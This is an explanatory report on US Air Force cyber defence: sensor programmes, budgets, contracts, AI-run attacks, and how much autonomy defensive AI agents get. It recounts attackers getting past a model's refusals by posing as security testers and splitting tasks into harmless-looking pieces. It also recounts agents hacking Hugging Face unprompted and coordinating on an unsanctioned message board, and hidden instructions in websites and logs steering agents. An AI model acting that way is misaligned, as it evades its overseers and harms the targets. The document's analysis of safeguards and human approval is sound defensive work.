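Since at least July 2023, the Air Force had been planning the kind of sensors Hensley wanted. A notice from that month, reproduced by SAM Daily (2023), describes the Integrated Defensive Cyberspace System (IDCS). The system would be based on a common sensor platform, either fixed in a server rack or packed into a small mobile kit. The sensors would process data locally, and staff would control them through the cloud.

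In October 2024, a few weeks after the interviews about alerts, Hensley said IDCS would replace the command's older hunting system and another portable kit. Hensley wanted two of the new kits at every base. Airmen would first do a "terrain analysis", a study of the network to decide where to put sensors, because covering everything was "cost prohibitive". Hensley called this "precision sensor deployment", so the "precision sensors" mentioned in September were probably ordinary sensors in carefully chosen places.

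The new kits were larger and more expensive than the old ones, and Hensley could not say when they would arrive because that depended on "sustained funding". Breaking Defense's *Air Force’s new cloud-based cyber defense system to protect ‘soft underbelly’* (2024) noted that the programme already appeared to be behind schedule. The Air Force had expected IDCS to be fully under way by the middle or end of fiscal 2024.

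Research money for IDCS comes from a budget line called AF Defensive Cyberspace Operations. According to HigherGov's *AF Defensive Cyberspace Operations*, the line pays for the sensor platform, a platform for storing and analysing large amounts of data, and Firestarter, a research effort that includes AI for cyber defence. The table combines HigherGov's figures with those in the Department of War's *FY 2027 President's Budget Exhibit R-1* (2026), the Pentagon's official table of research spending.

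| Fiscal year | Air Force request | Amount provided |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | not compared | $16.2 million |
| 2024 | not compared | $62.1 million |
| 2025 | $113.2 million | $83.2 million |
| 2026 | $95.0 million | $121.4 million |
| 2027 | $76.8 million | not yet final |

The steepest rise, nearly fourfold, came in fiscal 2024, which ended less than two weeks after Hensley's September interviews, so the interviews cannot have caused it. In 2026 the line received $26 million more than the Air Force had requested. That increase is the most likely to have been a response to Hensley, but the tables do not show what it was for.

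For 2027 the Air Force asked for 37 per cent less for this research and development line than it had received the year before. The department's total request rose by 34 per cent in the same year, according to Spangdahlem Air Base's report of testimony by Troy Meink, the Secretary of the Air Force. The smaller request does not necessarily mean fewer sensors, because the Air Force buys and operates finished equipment with money from other accounts. A programme moving from development to purchase would show the same drop.

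A smaller budget line paid for software that shows which parts of the network each mission depends on. Hensley needed this information to find the "key nodes". HigherGov's *Cyberspace and DoDIN Operations* describes dashboards fed by IDCS sensors, first for the Pacific and from 2026 for missions worldwide. The line received about $10 million in 2026, but the official table has no request under that heading for 2027, so the work either ended or moved to another line.

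The budget therefore included the sensors and some AI research, but these documents do not list any sum for AI that sorts alerts. Such a tool could be part of the IDCS data platform, whose stated aims include automated decision-making, or it could be funded from an account for everyday operations.

The large increases in cyber spending were elsewhere. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that the Pentagon's planned spending on cyberspace would rise from about $15.1 billion in 2026 to nearly $20.5 billion in 2027. US Cyber Command asked for $138 million for AI in cyber operations, up 2,660 per cent from what must have been about $5 million, according to Breaking Defense's *CYBERCOM requests 2,660 percent increase in AI for cyber operations*. Some of the tools could reach the Air Force teams that work for Cyber Command, but Hensley would not control the money.

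### The plan to raise the command's status

When Hensley gave the interviews, the command was expecting to move up in the Air Force hierarchy. On 12 February 2024 Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, announced a reorganisation meant to prepare the service for competition with China. One of its roughly two dozen changes was to make Air Forces Cyber a "standalone Service Component Command", according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force, Space Force announce sweeping changes to maintain superiority*. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force realigns to ensure readiness, future competitiveness* states that the command would leave Air Combat Command and report to the Secretary through the Chief of Staff.

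The Air Force was slow to settle the details. In April 2024, DefenseScoop (2024) reported that the service had explained little about what the new organisation would look like. In August, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *As Questions Hang Over the 16th Air Force, New Boss Moves* described the future of the Sixteenth Air Force as uncertain. The plan concerned Air Forces Cyber, but the Sixteenth also flew reconnaissance aircraft and forecast the weather, and someone would have to take charge of that work.

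Hensley thought the change could delay the funding request because it would require moving staff. But Hensley also saw it as a "clear signal" of Kendall's support, which could bring more money and more freedom in how to use it. Reporting directly to the Secretary would also have bypassed a headquarters that has to weigh network sensors against the needs of fighter squadrons.

The next administration dropped much of the reorganisation. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USAF's 'Re-Optimization'* reported that in October 2025 Meink abandoned a planned command for setting weapons requirements. A memo in December cancelled the same promotion for Air Forces Central and for the headquarters responsible for North America, according to Defense One (2025). A former defence official told the outlet that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's order to reduce the number of generals and admirals had probably ensured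 that many of the planned commands would not go ahead. The U.S. Air Force's *Update on recent DAF efforts* lists the component commands among the plans it "terminated".

Air Forces Cyber did not get its promotion either. In summer 2026 an official article carried by Air University still placed it under Air Combat Command. It never gained the direct access to the Secretary that Hensley had hoped for. The command avoided the upheaval of a move, but more than a year of not knowing whether it would move may have made a large purchase harder to plan.

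### Coordination in 2025 and the orders of January 2026

At a conference in September 2025, Hensley described a plan to bring network monitoring and the cyber protection teams closer together. The plan needed little new money and no promotion. AFCEA reported that it would depend on a sensor strategy and a data strategy.

Hensley gave the reasons at the same conference, in a discussion transcribed in AFA's *The Expanding Cyber Threat* (2025). IDCS would put sensors at every base, from "tier one" sensors protecting the whole base to small "tier three" sensors protecting individual weapon systems. The sensors would produce a huge amount of extra data. "So how are we doing the content triage, the metadata analysis," Hensley asked, in almost the same terms as a year earlier, so the command was evidently still looking for the answer.

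The moderator asked Hensley where in the Air Force budget an extra million dollars should go. Hensley chose outdated equipment over sensors and AI, meaning software and hardware whose makers no longer fix known weaknesses. The bill for replacing it had been $9 billion a couple of years earlier, so a million dollars would cover about 0.01 per cent. Hensley's second choice was the staff who watch the networks. The order makes sense, because replacing a vulnerable machine can keep out an intruder that a sensor could only detect after entry.

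On 9 January 2026 the Pentagon issued three memoranda on AI, which the law firm Holland & Knight summarises in *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*. The first ordered the department to become an "AI-first" force and named seven leading projects, including AI agents for battle management, simulations, and access to advanced AI models for about three million staff. None of the seven is mainly about defending networks, but each part of the department also had to propose at least three projects of its own within 30 days.

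The second memorandum reorganised the Pentagon's main data platform so that AI agents and other software could draw on it more easily. The third put a single chief technology officer in charge of innovation. From fiscal 2028, the officials who manage groups of programmes must also set aside money to add new technology quickly. This might let a command in Hensley's position add an AI tool to an existing system without waiting for a new budget line.

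Several of the general rules could help the command more directly:

- Anyone who refuses to share data with a cleared user must justify the refusal within seven days.
- A board that meets monthly can waive requirements not set by law, including those that delay the approval of software for use on military networks.
- In future purchases, a main criterion is whether the supplier can deploy the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release.

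The first two rules address obstacles for a tool that has to work on unclassified, secret and top secret data. The third suits a field where models improve within months, but a new model can make different mistakes from the old one, so the command would need to test each replacement on its own alerts. The board can also waive testing requirements, which would be risky for an alert filter because it can look efficient even when it dismisses alerts about real attacks.

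The Air Force published its own data and AI strategies on 22 April 2026, according to Edwards Air Force Base. Like the memoranda, the strategies set a direction, but a command still needed a contract and money to follow it.

### The contracts

Four contracts are relevant to the request. Most have a ceiling, which is the most the government may order over the life of the contract, though it can order much less. Money counts as committed only when the government sets it aside for particular work, which may still take years or fail.

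| Contractor and purpose | Awarded | Maximum value | Ends | Offers | Known commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Unicorns, software platform for IDCS | 27 February 2025 | $92.1 million | February 2030 | 1 | $23.2 million |
| GDIT, zero trust platform | January 2026 | $120 million | not announced | not announced | not announced |
| World Wide Technology, AI for a security operations center | 18 May 2026 | $40 million | 17 May 2031 | 50 | $11.3 million at award |
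| World Wide Technology, support for the 688th wing | 27 August 2026 | $99 million | 14 September 2031 | 22 | none at award |

**IDCS software.** Defense Unicorns, a Colorado software company, won the first of these contracts five months after the interviews. Federal Compass, a database of government contracts, lists the contract's ceiling and the single offer received. USAspending, the government's spending record, shows a first order of $12.7 million to improve the Air Force's cyber security and make software easier to deliver and maintain.

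This contract indirectly supports the sensor half of the 2024 request. A common software platform lets the Air Force update many sensors in the same way instead of maintaining each type separately. The contract records do not show how many sensors the platform has connected.

The Air Force was also looking for companies to do a much larger share of the work. In a notice listed on BidNet Direct, a public tender site, it asked for firms able to develop, install and maintain IDCS and to maintain existing systems, including the 33rd squadron's main tool and the old hunting system. The Air Force ended this inquiry on 11 May 2026, according to FedOps, a similar site. The notice's wording suggests that IDCS was still maturing more than a year and a half after the Air Force had expected it to be fully under way.

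**Zero trust.** General Dynamics Information Technology (GDIT) received the largest order. Zero trust is a security design that checks every user and device at each request, wherever they are on the network. In the forged-email example, an intruder with an employee's stolen password might still fail to open a file server, because the server would also check the intruder's computer and whether the employee normally had access.

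GovCon Wire's *GDIT Books $120M Air Force Task Order for Zero Trust Delivery* reports that the platform is to cover all classification levels and more than a million users at 187 bases. The $120 million order comes to about $120 per user or $640,000 per base. GDIT said the order would let the Air Force meet the Pentagon's zero trust mandate before its September 2027 deadline.

The order's main purpose is to control access, which sets it apart from the 2024 request, even though GDIT describes the platform as "AI-enabled" and promises threat detection. The Air Force had to meet the mandate regardless of how many alerts the command received. Hensley still regarded the work as part of the same defence, and in September 2025 named zero trust, the gateway programme behind this order and IDCS together. Better access control could stop some intrusions before they spread, but it could also add to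 the alerts, since every refused access request is a possible warning sign.

**AI in the security operations centre.** The contract that best matches Hensley's request for AI came 20 months later. The Department of War's *Contracts for May 18, 2026* (2026) announced an award to World Wide Technology, a Missouri technology company, for an "Artificial Intelligence-Enterprise Enabled Security Operations Center". The work is in San Antonio, where the 688th wing has its headquarters, and Air Combat Command's purchasing centre manages the contract.

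The Air Force received 50 submissions, compared with one for the ELICSAR data platform in 2024 and one for the IDCS software in 2025. Of the $11.3 million for the first order, $7.2 million came from the operations budget and $4.1 million from the research budget, so the Air Force was probably paying for some development as well as services or ready-made tools.

The announcement describes the purpose only as providing "cyberspace security measures and countermeasures". It does not mention alerts or triage, name the AI products, or say how accurate they must be. The title and location suggest that the contract was awarded in response to the request, but they do not show that it covers all 2.5 million alerts.

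The contract is also probably too small to pay for a language model to investigate every alert. Spread evenly over five years, $40 million is $8 million a year, or slightly less than one cent per alert. The AI agents that Tsegai and colleagues tested cost about 11 cents per alert in computing alone. Prices have fallen since, but World Wide Technology also has to pay its engineers.

World Wide Technology won a second, larger contract on 27 August 2026. It directly supports the 688th wing, which watches the networks, but Bennet (2026), in *USAF Awards WWT $99M Contract to Support Cyberspace Wing*, describes the work as professional cybersecurity and engineering services. The programme's name refers to assurance, risk and governance, which suggests that much of the work is checking whether systems meet security rules.

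The contract's ceiling allows spending of nearly $20 million a year. If each contractor cost $200,000 a year, that would pay for about 100 people, equal to 3 per cent of the wing's current workforce. They could relieve some of the shortage Hensley described, and hiring them would be consistent with the September 2025 plea for more resources for the people who monitor the networks. But Hensley argued in 2024 that extra people could not keep up with the alerts, and this contract mainly pays for labour. The Air Force had committed no money to it at the time of the award.

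## Defending against attacks run by AI, August to December 2026

On 26 August 2026, the day before the Air Force awarded the contract to support the 688th wing, Hensley told a conference in Montgomery, Alabama, that "autonomous, agentic AI orchestrated attacks are possible today", Breaking Defense reported. He meant attacks by AI agents, systems that carry out a series of actions with little or no human direction. In 2024 the command had worried publicly about the number of alerts, and by August 2026 it was also worried about the speed of attackers.

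Hensley attributed the change to frontier AI, meaning the most capable models at a given time. According to Guzman, Hensley said such a model could carry out every step of the military kill chain against a network on its own: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. On a network, this might mean finding a server, working out what software it runs, watching it for changes, choosing a weakness, breaking in and checking the result. Hensley said AI agents had cut the time needed for reconnaissance and writing attack code from months or years to "minutes and seconds". The models also gave non-state groups abilities that used to require expert programmers.

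An analyst who spends 30 minutes on an alert is fast enough to stop an intruder who needs three days to get from the first computer to a valuable server, but not one who needs ten minutes, even if that alert is first in the queue. "We must field defenses that move just as fast," Hensley said.

### The campaign plan

The command responded with a campaign plan for defensive cyber operations, following one for offensive operations the year before. The defensive plan has four parts, but neither Guzman nor Breaking Defense reports a budget, timetable or specific AI tool for any of them.

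Hensley called the first part, "harden", the command's "bread and butter". It covers round-the-clock monitoring by the security and network operations centers, incident response by cyber protection teams, and the use of specialised equipment to hunt for intruders. The 688th wing's quarantine of computers that fail a security check also belongs here. Such routine work probably becomes more valuable as attackers adopt AI, because an AI agent can easily try every known weakness on every machine it can reach.

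"Deliberate defense" means protecting some networks before others. Hensley named the networks for nuclear command, global logistics and critical infrastructure as priorities. If the same suspicious program appeared on an office network and a nuclear communications network, and only one cyber protection team was free, the team would go to the nuclear network.

The third part, "proactive cost imposition", is the least conventional. Hensley wanted to confuse attackers, send them messages and divert them so that they would waste time. For example, the defenders could set up a decoy server that appears to hold flight schedules and fill it with invented files and passwords. Since nobody has a legitimate reason to open it, almost any contact with it is suspicious, so a decoy should produce far fewer false positives than an ordinary sensor. Wasting an AI agent's time may hurt an attacker less than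 wasting a human hacker's, because machine time is cheap, but people may still have to check what the agent brings back.

Hensley also asked, "What is it that we can do to attack them for attacking us?" The command's article leaves out this question and describes the third part as detecting, disrupting and mitigating hostile activity quickly. Retaliation is riskier than a decoy because attackers often work through other people's equipment, so a fast counterattack on the apparent source of an intrusion might hit somebody's home router. Mondaq's *Cybercapsule August 2026* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the FBI and private partners disrupted a network of roughly 2 million hijacked home devices that criminals used to route their traffic.

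### How zero trust slows an intruder

The fourth part, "defensive architecture design", consists mostly of zero trust, the access control that the Air Force hired GDIT to deliver. Older designs inspected traffic at the network's boundary and trusted most of what was inside. Zero trust is designed on the assumption that an intruder may already be inside, and it aims to keep that intruder, even an AI agent, from reaching anything useful.

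Hensley listed several methods that work together. Identity and access management records who each user is and what they may open. Multi-factor authentication requires a second proof of identity besides the password, such as a card. Microsegmentation divides a network into small zones and blocks traffic between them unless someone has approved it.

Suppose an AI agent has taken over one computer on a base with 1,000 machines. If the network has no internal divisions, the agent can try to contact the other 999. If administrators have divided the network into 50 zones of 20 machines, it can directly reach only the other 19 machines in its zone. To open a file server in another zone, it would need an approved route and the password and card of an employee who has permission to use the server.

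These checks have an advantage over sensors when the attacker is fast, because they work even if nobody notices the attack. An agent that can guess 100 passwords a second still lacks the card it needs to log in. Each refusal is also recorded, so an agent that tries a stolen password on hundreds of systems is easy to notice.

Zero trust limits the damage but does not prevent all of it. If the employee has already logged in, an agent in control of the computer may be able to use the open session and read whatever the employee can read. A system administrator's computer would give it much more access. Old equipment may not support the checks, and how well the zones work depends on how well the command knows which missions need which connections. The Pentagon's deadline for zero trust was still more than a year away when Hensley spoke.

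### Attacks that AI has already carried out

The best-documented case occurred almost a year before the speech. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers used Claude Code, a version of Anthropic's model for programming, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

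The attackers first had to get around the model's training to refuse such work. They claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and to be testing defences. Their software also split each attack into small technical tasks, such as scanning a network or checking a password, that looked harmless on their own.

The AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. People chose the targets and decided whether to go from scanning to breaking in, whether to use stolen passwords to move further through the network, and which data to take. In one example from Anthropic, the AI spent 1 to 4 hours finding a weakness, writing code to exploit it, getting in and looking around, while the human operator spent 2 to 10 minutes. Extracting a database took the AI another 2 to 6 hours and the operator 5 to 20 minutes. At 10 minutes of attention for every 2 hours of machine work, one person could supervise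 12 break-ins at once.

Most of the attempts seem to have failed, since Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of successful intrusions. The model's output often overstated its results. It included passwords that didn't work and presented public information as an important discovery, so the attackers had to check everything. They relied mainly on standard, freely available tools, some of which defenders could presumably detect with existing signatures. Anthropic could see only the use of its own model, and its account is hard for outsiders to check because it does not name the victims.

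By summer 2026 there were more cases:

- In the second quarter, a suspected criminal used an AI chatbot to build and run a mass theft of login details in under six hours, according to Google's threat researchers, whose findings appear in Morris's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow*.
- During the first four days of July, AI agents compromised 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. The operation then spread to suppliers and at least seven energy companies. Paubox's *AI agents complete a four day intrusion* cites The Register, whose report attributes the campaign to operators with suspected links to a state.
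- On 6 July, researchers announced the first documented ransomware attack in which an agent did everything from reconnaissance to delivering the ransom demand, Mondaq reports.
- In August, the US cybersecurity agency CISA warned that attackers were using scripts written with AI's help against industrial controllers, according to ZeroFox (2026).

AI agents can also attack without being ordered to. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how agents that OpenAI was running hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, over several days in July and coordinated through an unsanctioned message board.

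These cases support Hensley's main point that AI can run most of an attack. They support "minutes and seconds" less well, because the campaigns took hours or days, though single steps were much faster and the 2025 operation made several requests a second at its peak. Attacks using newer models may come somewhat closer to that speed. The Google case also supports the claim about non-state groups, since one apparently ordinary criminal did in an afternoon what might otherwise have required a team.

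Hensley was wrong to say in the speech that nobody had been talking about frontier AI models the year before, or even six months before. Anthropic's report, published nine months before the speech, discusses how attackers could use "frontier AI models". Around the turn of the year, Axios described a race between attackers and defenders to use AI. In its January 2026 memoranda, the Pentagon told buyers to favour suppliers who could deploy the latest models within 30 days.

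The Army had discussed the threat too, bringing companies to the Pentagon earlier in 2026 to work through a scenario in which an enemy launched thousands of autonomous cyber attacks at once, according to AFCEA's *The Army Seeks Solutions To Respond Agentically to Cyber Threats*. The exact date is not public, so the meeting may have taken place within Hensley's six months.

Hensley may have meant that the latest models were a large step beyond those of 2025, and went on to call them "a rather recent development and capability". That claim is easier to defend, but the warning signs were public well before the spring of 2026, and the command had time to prepare.

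### From sorting alerts to acting on them

In 2024 Hensley had asked for software that sorts alerts and passes the difficult ones to people. Such software saves time on sorting, but a difficult case must still wait for an analyst, and perhaps for a second squadron with the authority to change the affected machine. If sorting takes ten seconds and the wait takes 40 minutes, faster sorting hardly helps.

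An agent that acts would remove the wait. In the forged-email example, a sorting tool would report that the office computer is probably infected and recommend cutting it off. An acting agent would cut it off, block the outside server at the gateway and suspend the employee's account. This is a small technical change, because a model that can already search logs through one piece of software can send a command through another. But when a sorting tool wrongly flags a healthy computer, an analyst loses some time, whereas an acting agent that makes the same mistake takes the computer away from someone who may need it.

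The Air Force has revealed little about whether it wants agents of this second kind. The Army has been much more open. During the exercise at the Pentagon, staff identified about 20 possible capabilities and chose three to pursue. The first is Project Griffin. The second extends Panoptic Junction, an existing tool for spotting threats, so that it can also act and perhaps deceive attackers. The third would use agents to test the security of the Army's network and its suppliers.

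The formal request for Griffin came out in August 2026, and companies had until the 27th to reply. IC News's *Army seeks Project Griffin* reproduces the main requirements. The system, called the Intelligent Response and Orchestration Node (IRON), must read alerts from many sources almost as they arrive, separate real threats from false positives, and take defensive actions such as isolating a computer or blocking traffic. It must also create or update a service ticket for every action, so staff can later see what it did.

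IRON would send commands to security products the network already has, such as Microsoft's Defender antivirus software, according to DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs*. It would therefore not need its own controls on each machine. The commands fall into seven groups, from temporary firewall blocks to repairing weaknesses in software. Administrators must be able to set how confident the system has to be before it takes each level of action.

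More than 100 companies applied, and the Army narrowed them to ten, then two. *Army taps AWS and WWT to boost AI-enabled cybersecurity initiative* (Harper, 2026) reports that the Army announced in October that it had chosen Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology for a pilot worth $2.6 million in total. World Wide Technology also holds the Air Force's May 2026 contract for AI in a security operations center. One of its executives wrote on LinkedIn that the Army prototype, which connects agents to the tools and data that cyber teams use, "mirrors similar efforts" for the Air Force. This suggests the Air Force may be trying something like Griffin, but a seller's LinkedIn post can't establish how much the agents may do.

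### What agents cost and how they can be attacked

Wayne Sok, who manages the Army's defensive cyber products, told companies in August that a successful pilot would be a problem if it ended in "an inflated cost". An agent costs more to run when it investigates more alerts, because it uses more tokens. At the 11 cents per alert that Tsegai and colleagues measured, Griffin's entire $2.6 million would pay to investigate about 24 million alerts, which the Air Force command receives in less than ten days. Prices have fallen since that test, but an attacker could push the bill up again by deliberately setting off alerts.

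Sok also worried that the agents could become targets. "If the adversaries attack our agents, now we're exposed," he said. An agent needs powers similar to an administrator's to isolate computers and suspend accounts. Anyone who took control of the agent would gain those powers, so the Army wants IRON to work under zero trust rules like any other user.

An attacker might be able to manipulate a defensive agent without breaking into it. In July 2026, researchers found malicious websites with hidden instructions that tricked AI agents into making payments, according to Mondaq. Text in a network's logs can mislead a defensive agent in a similar way. If the agent only sorts alerts, the likely harm is a missed intrusion. If it can also act on them, an attacker might get it to take a healthy, important server offline by planting false evidence of an infection.

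### The Army's team of agents

Army Cyber Command, the Army's counterpart to Air Forces Cyber, has been training its own AI agents since April 2026. It set up Task Force Lexington, which began with almost a dozen people under a colonel. The first agents had narrow jobs such as data engineer. By October the task force had "mapped out" an entire cyber protection team of agents (Lawrence, 2026, *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations*).

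Each agent starts in a sandbox, a closed environment where its mistakes can do little harm. People check its work and retrain it, then let it into the Army's real network with limited permissions. "As they get trained and learn, we open the framework up," said Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads the command. Every agent has the same work role as a human specialist, so supervisors can judge it by a familiar standard.

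Eubank said in October that a person still supervised all the agents' work. Ceder (2026) reports in *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* that the agents check in with the human team every day and that a board decides which tasks an agent may eventually do unsupervised. According to TechRadar's *US Army trains AI agents for cyber missions*, commanders decide which risks machines may handle.

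Eubank said one agent took two days to do work that had taken an analytics support officer six months. That would be about 60 times faster in working days, but Eubank did not describe the task or the quality of the result. Eubank also said that none of the agents had "strayed" so far. This is encouraging but is only weak evidence of how they would behave with more freedom, because people have been watching them closely and restricting what they can do.

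The Air Force's cyber protection teams are small and have to choose which networks to examine, so such agents could help them. Army Cyber Command already shares its tools with other military cyber organisations. Hunting for intruders is probably a safer first use for the agents than responding automatically, because an agent can search a network for signs of an intruder without changing anything on it.

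### Should a person approve each action?

The argument for letting software act without waiting for an analyst is that people may respond too slowly. At two requests a second, an attacker's agent could make 1,200 requests in the ten minutes it might take to find an analyst, explain the situation and get an answer. Some of those requests would reach the next machine. Sok said the Army was responding to threats "at the human speed" and needed to do so at machine speed. In the 2025 espionage campaign, the attackers waited for human approval at several points, but they chose when to pause, and other attackers need not pause at all.

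The case against letting software disconnect machines automatically is that it would make mistakes. In the earlier worked example, even the best filter passed on 500 alerts a day, and only half were real. If software cut off a different machine for each alert, it would disconnect about 250 healthy machines every day. Most might be office computers, whose users would be annoyed. But one might be used to plan an air mission or pass on a missile warning, and disconnecting it would greatly help an enemy.

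A simple calculation shows why the answer should differ from one machine to another. Let p be the probability that an alert is real. Let L be the extra harm an intruder would do while the defenders waited for a person, and C the harm of cutting off a healthy machine. Acting at once does less expected harm than waiting when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × C, which means when

p > C / (C + L).

Suppose that L is 20 units of harm for both an office laptop and a server used to plan air missions. If wrongly cutting off the laptop does 1 unit of harm, the software should act when the estimated probability of an attack is above about 5 per cent. If wrongly cutting off the server does 100 units, the threshold rises to about 83 per cent. A quick way to restore the server might reduce that harm from 100 units to 10, which would lower the threshold to about 33 per cent.

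The formula can give the wrong result if the estimate of p is poor, and a model that reports 90 per cent confidence may be right much less often than that. The formula also treats each machine separately. At the laptop's threshold, the software might cut off 20 healthy laptops for each infected one, which an office could tolerate once but not across a whole base on the same morning. An attacker who knew the thresholds could try to cause that, so the software should be limited in how many machines it can disconnect in an hour.

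The stakes are higher for agents that attack. Army documents obtained by The Intercept describe a planned system, ECHOTRIBBLE, whose agents would move through an opponent's networks and "neutralize" targets, which could include disabling or deleting them. *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) quotes David Krueger, a machine learning professor, who called such a mandate "incredibly dangerous" because AI systems had already attacked targets that nobody intended. Krueger founded an organisation that wants a moratorium on AI development, but the Hugging Face break-in supports his warning. A defensive agent works on equipment its owner controls and can repair, but nobody can undo an attack on a stranger's network in the same way. This is a reason to keep human approval for the retaliatory side of Hensley's third part, however fast the rest becomes.

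### Trust and training in the Air Force

Political leaders had already taken opposite positions on whether to let AI make decisions. In May 2026, Vice President JD Vance warned Air Force Academy graduates not to "submit" to AI (Stassis, 2026, *Vance advises Air Force Academy graduates to not concede decision making*). In July, former Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall compared machines with human operators and concluded, "Let the AI do it" (Stassis, 2026, *'Let the AI do it'*).

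At the Air Force's main conference in September, Michael Hiatt, chief technology officer of the defence company Epirus, spoke about defending against swarms of drones, when an airman may have only seconds to respond. He wanted people to approve the defensive system's actions at first, and later to start it and let it work on its own. *'It's not science fiction'* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the panelists also worried about "fast and reckless" enemy agents that might work under less oversight than American ones.

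Hiatt's plan only partly applies to networks. People defending against drones and people defending networks may both have too little time to ask permission. But a drone flying towards a base is usually a real object, and testers can measure on a range how often a weapon hits it. Most network alerts are false alarms, and the software has to decide whether there is an attack before responding. An airman could reasonably trust the counter-drone weapon sooner than the network agent. The speakers also worked for companies that supply such defences, which gave them a reason to be optimistic.

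Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, who has managed the Air Force's battle management programmes, looked forward to "high trust human machine teams" within five years in AFA's *AI Autonomy in the Fight*. But he has argued for starting with narrow uses, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, because operators then still know roughly what the result should look like and can notice when it is wrong. An experienced network analyst, for example, can easily judge whether to block one unfamiliar server but would struggle to judge a plan to reroute the traffic of 40 bases.

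After the conference, Tucker (2026) wrote in *Will airmen trust AI?* that getting people used to agents will require new doctrine, training and permissions. Training has progressed first. In August, *Air Force should regard AI as readiness issue across critical career fields* (Stassis, 2026) covered a report by the research organisation RAND that recommended short certificates airmen could collect over time to build their AI skills.

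On 17 November, Mark Gorak, one of the officials responsible for the Pentagon's cyber workforce, announced that AI would become a required part of training for every cybersecurity role. Vincent (2026) reports in *Pentagon elevates AI as a 'fundamental requirement' for cybersecurity staff training* that there are 79 such roles and that about 24,000 of roughly 240,000 jobs are empty. Commanders who are short of staff will be tempted to let AI agents act without approval simply because nobody is available to give it.

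Gorak also wants to hire people by testing them on realistic tasks, with AI allowed and a time limit they could not meet without it. This would show who can use the tools, but it might also favour candidates who accept the AI's answers without checking them. In Microsoft's trial, analysts missed far more malicious emails when the AI had wrongly labelled them harmless. A better test would include a few wrong answers from the AI and count how many each candidate caught.

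### Permission by degrees

Commanders can give an agent more or less freedom depending on the action and the machine. The table applies four levels of freedom to the infected computer in the forged-email example.

| Level | What the agent does | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Advise | Recommends cutting the computer off | Decides, and carries it out |
| Prepare | Gets the command ready | Approves or refuses it |
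| Act after a delay | Cuts the computer off after two minutes | Can stop it before then |
| Act with reversal | Cuts the computer off at once and reports it | Can undo it |

The Army's requirements for Griffin include controls for the last two levels. A "master kill switch" must stop pending actions within seconds, and an "undo" function must reverse commands the agents have given. The third level works only if someone is watching during the two-minute delay. On a night shift with 500 alerts, the delay might pass without anyone looking, and the agent would in effect be operating at the fourth level.

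The same agent could have different levels of autonomy for different jobs. It might block an unfamiliar outside server immediately, since removing the block later is quick, but wait for approval before isolating a server that supports flying operations. Choosing a level for software patches is harder, because a patch can fix a dangerous vulnerability but also stop an old program from working, and reversing it may mean restarting the machine. Deleting files should probably stay at the lowest level unless a separate copy exists.

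Reversing a command also doesn't repair harm it has already caused. If an agent wrongly disconnects a computer for 20 minutes and an aircraft's new orders arrive during that time, reconnecting the computer will not help the crew who missed them. The agent also has to leave one protected channel open when it isolates a computer, so that the command to reconnect can reach it.

Before an agent moves up a level, staff could have it record what it would do while people keep making the decisions. To be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one in 1,000 of its isolations would be wrong, they would need about 3,000 proposed isolations in a row without an error. At ten a day, that would take ten months, and by then a newer model might have replaced the one they were testing. Replaying old incidents and staging harmless attacks would produce results sooner, though an agent that passes those tests may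 still do badly against new attacks.
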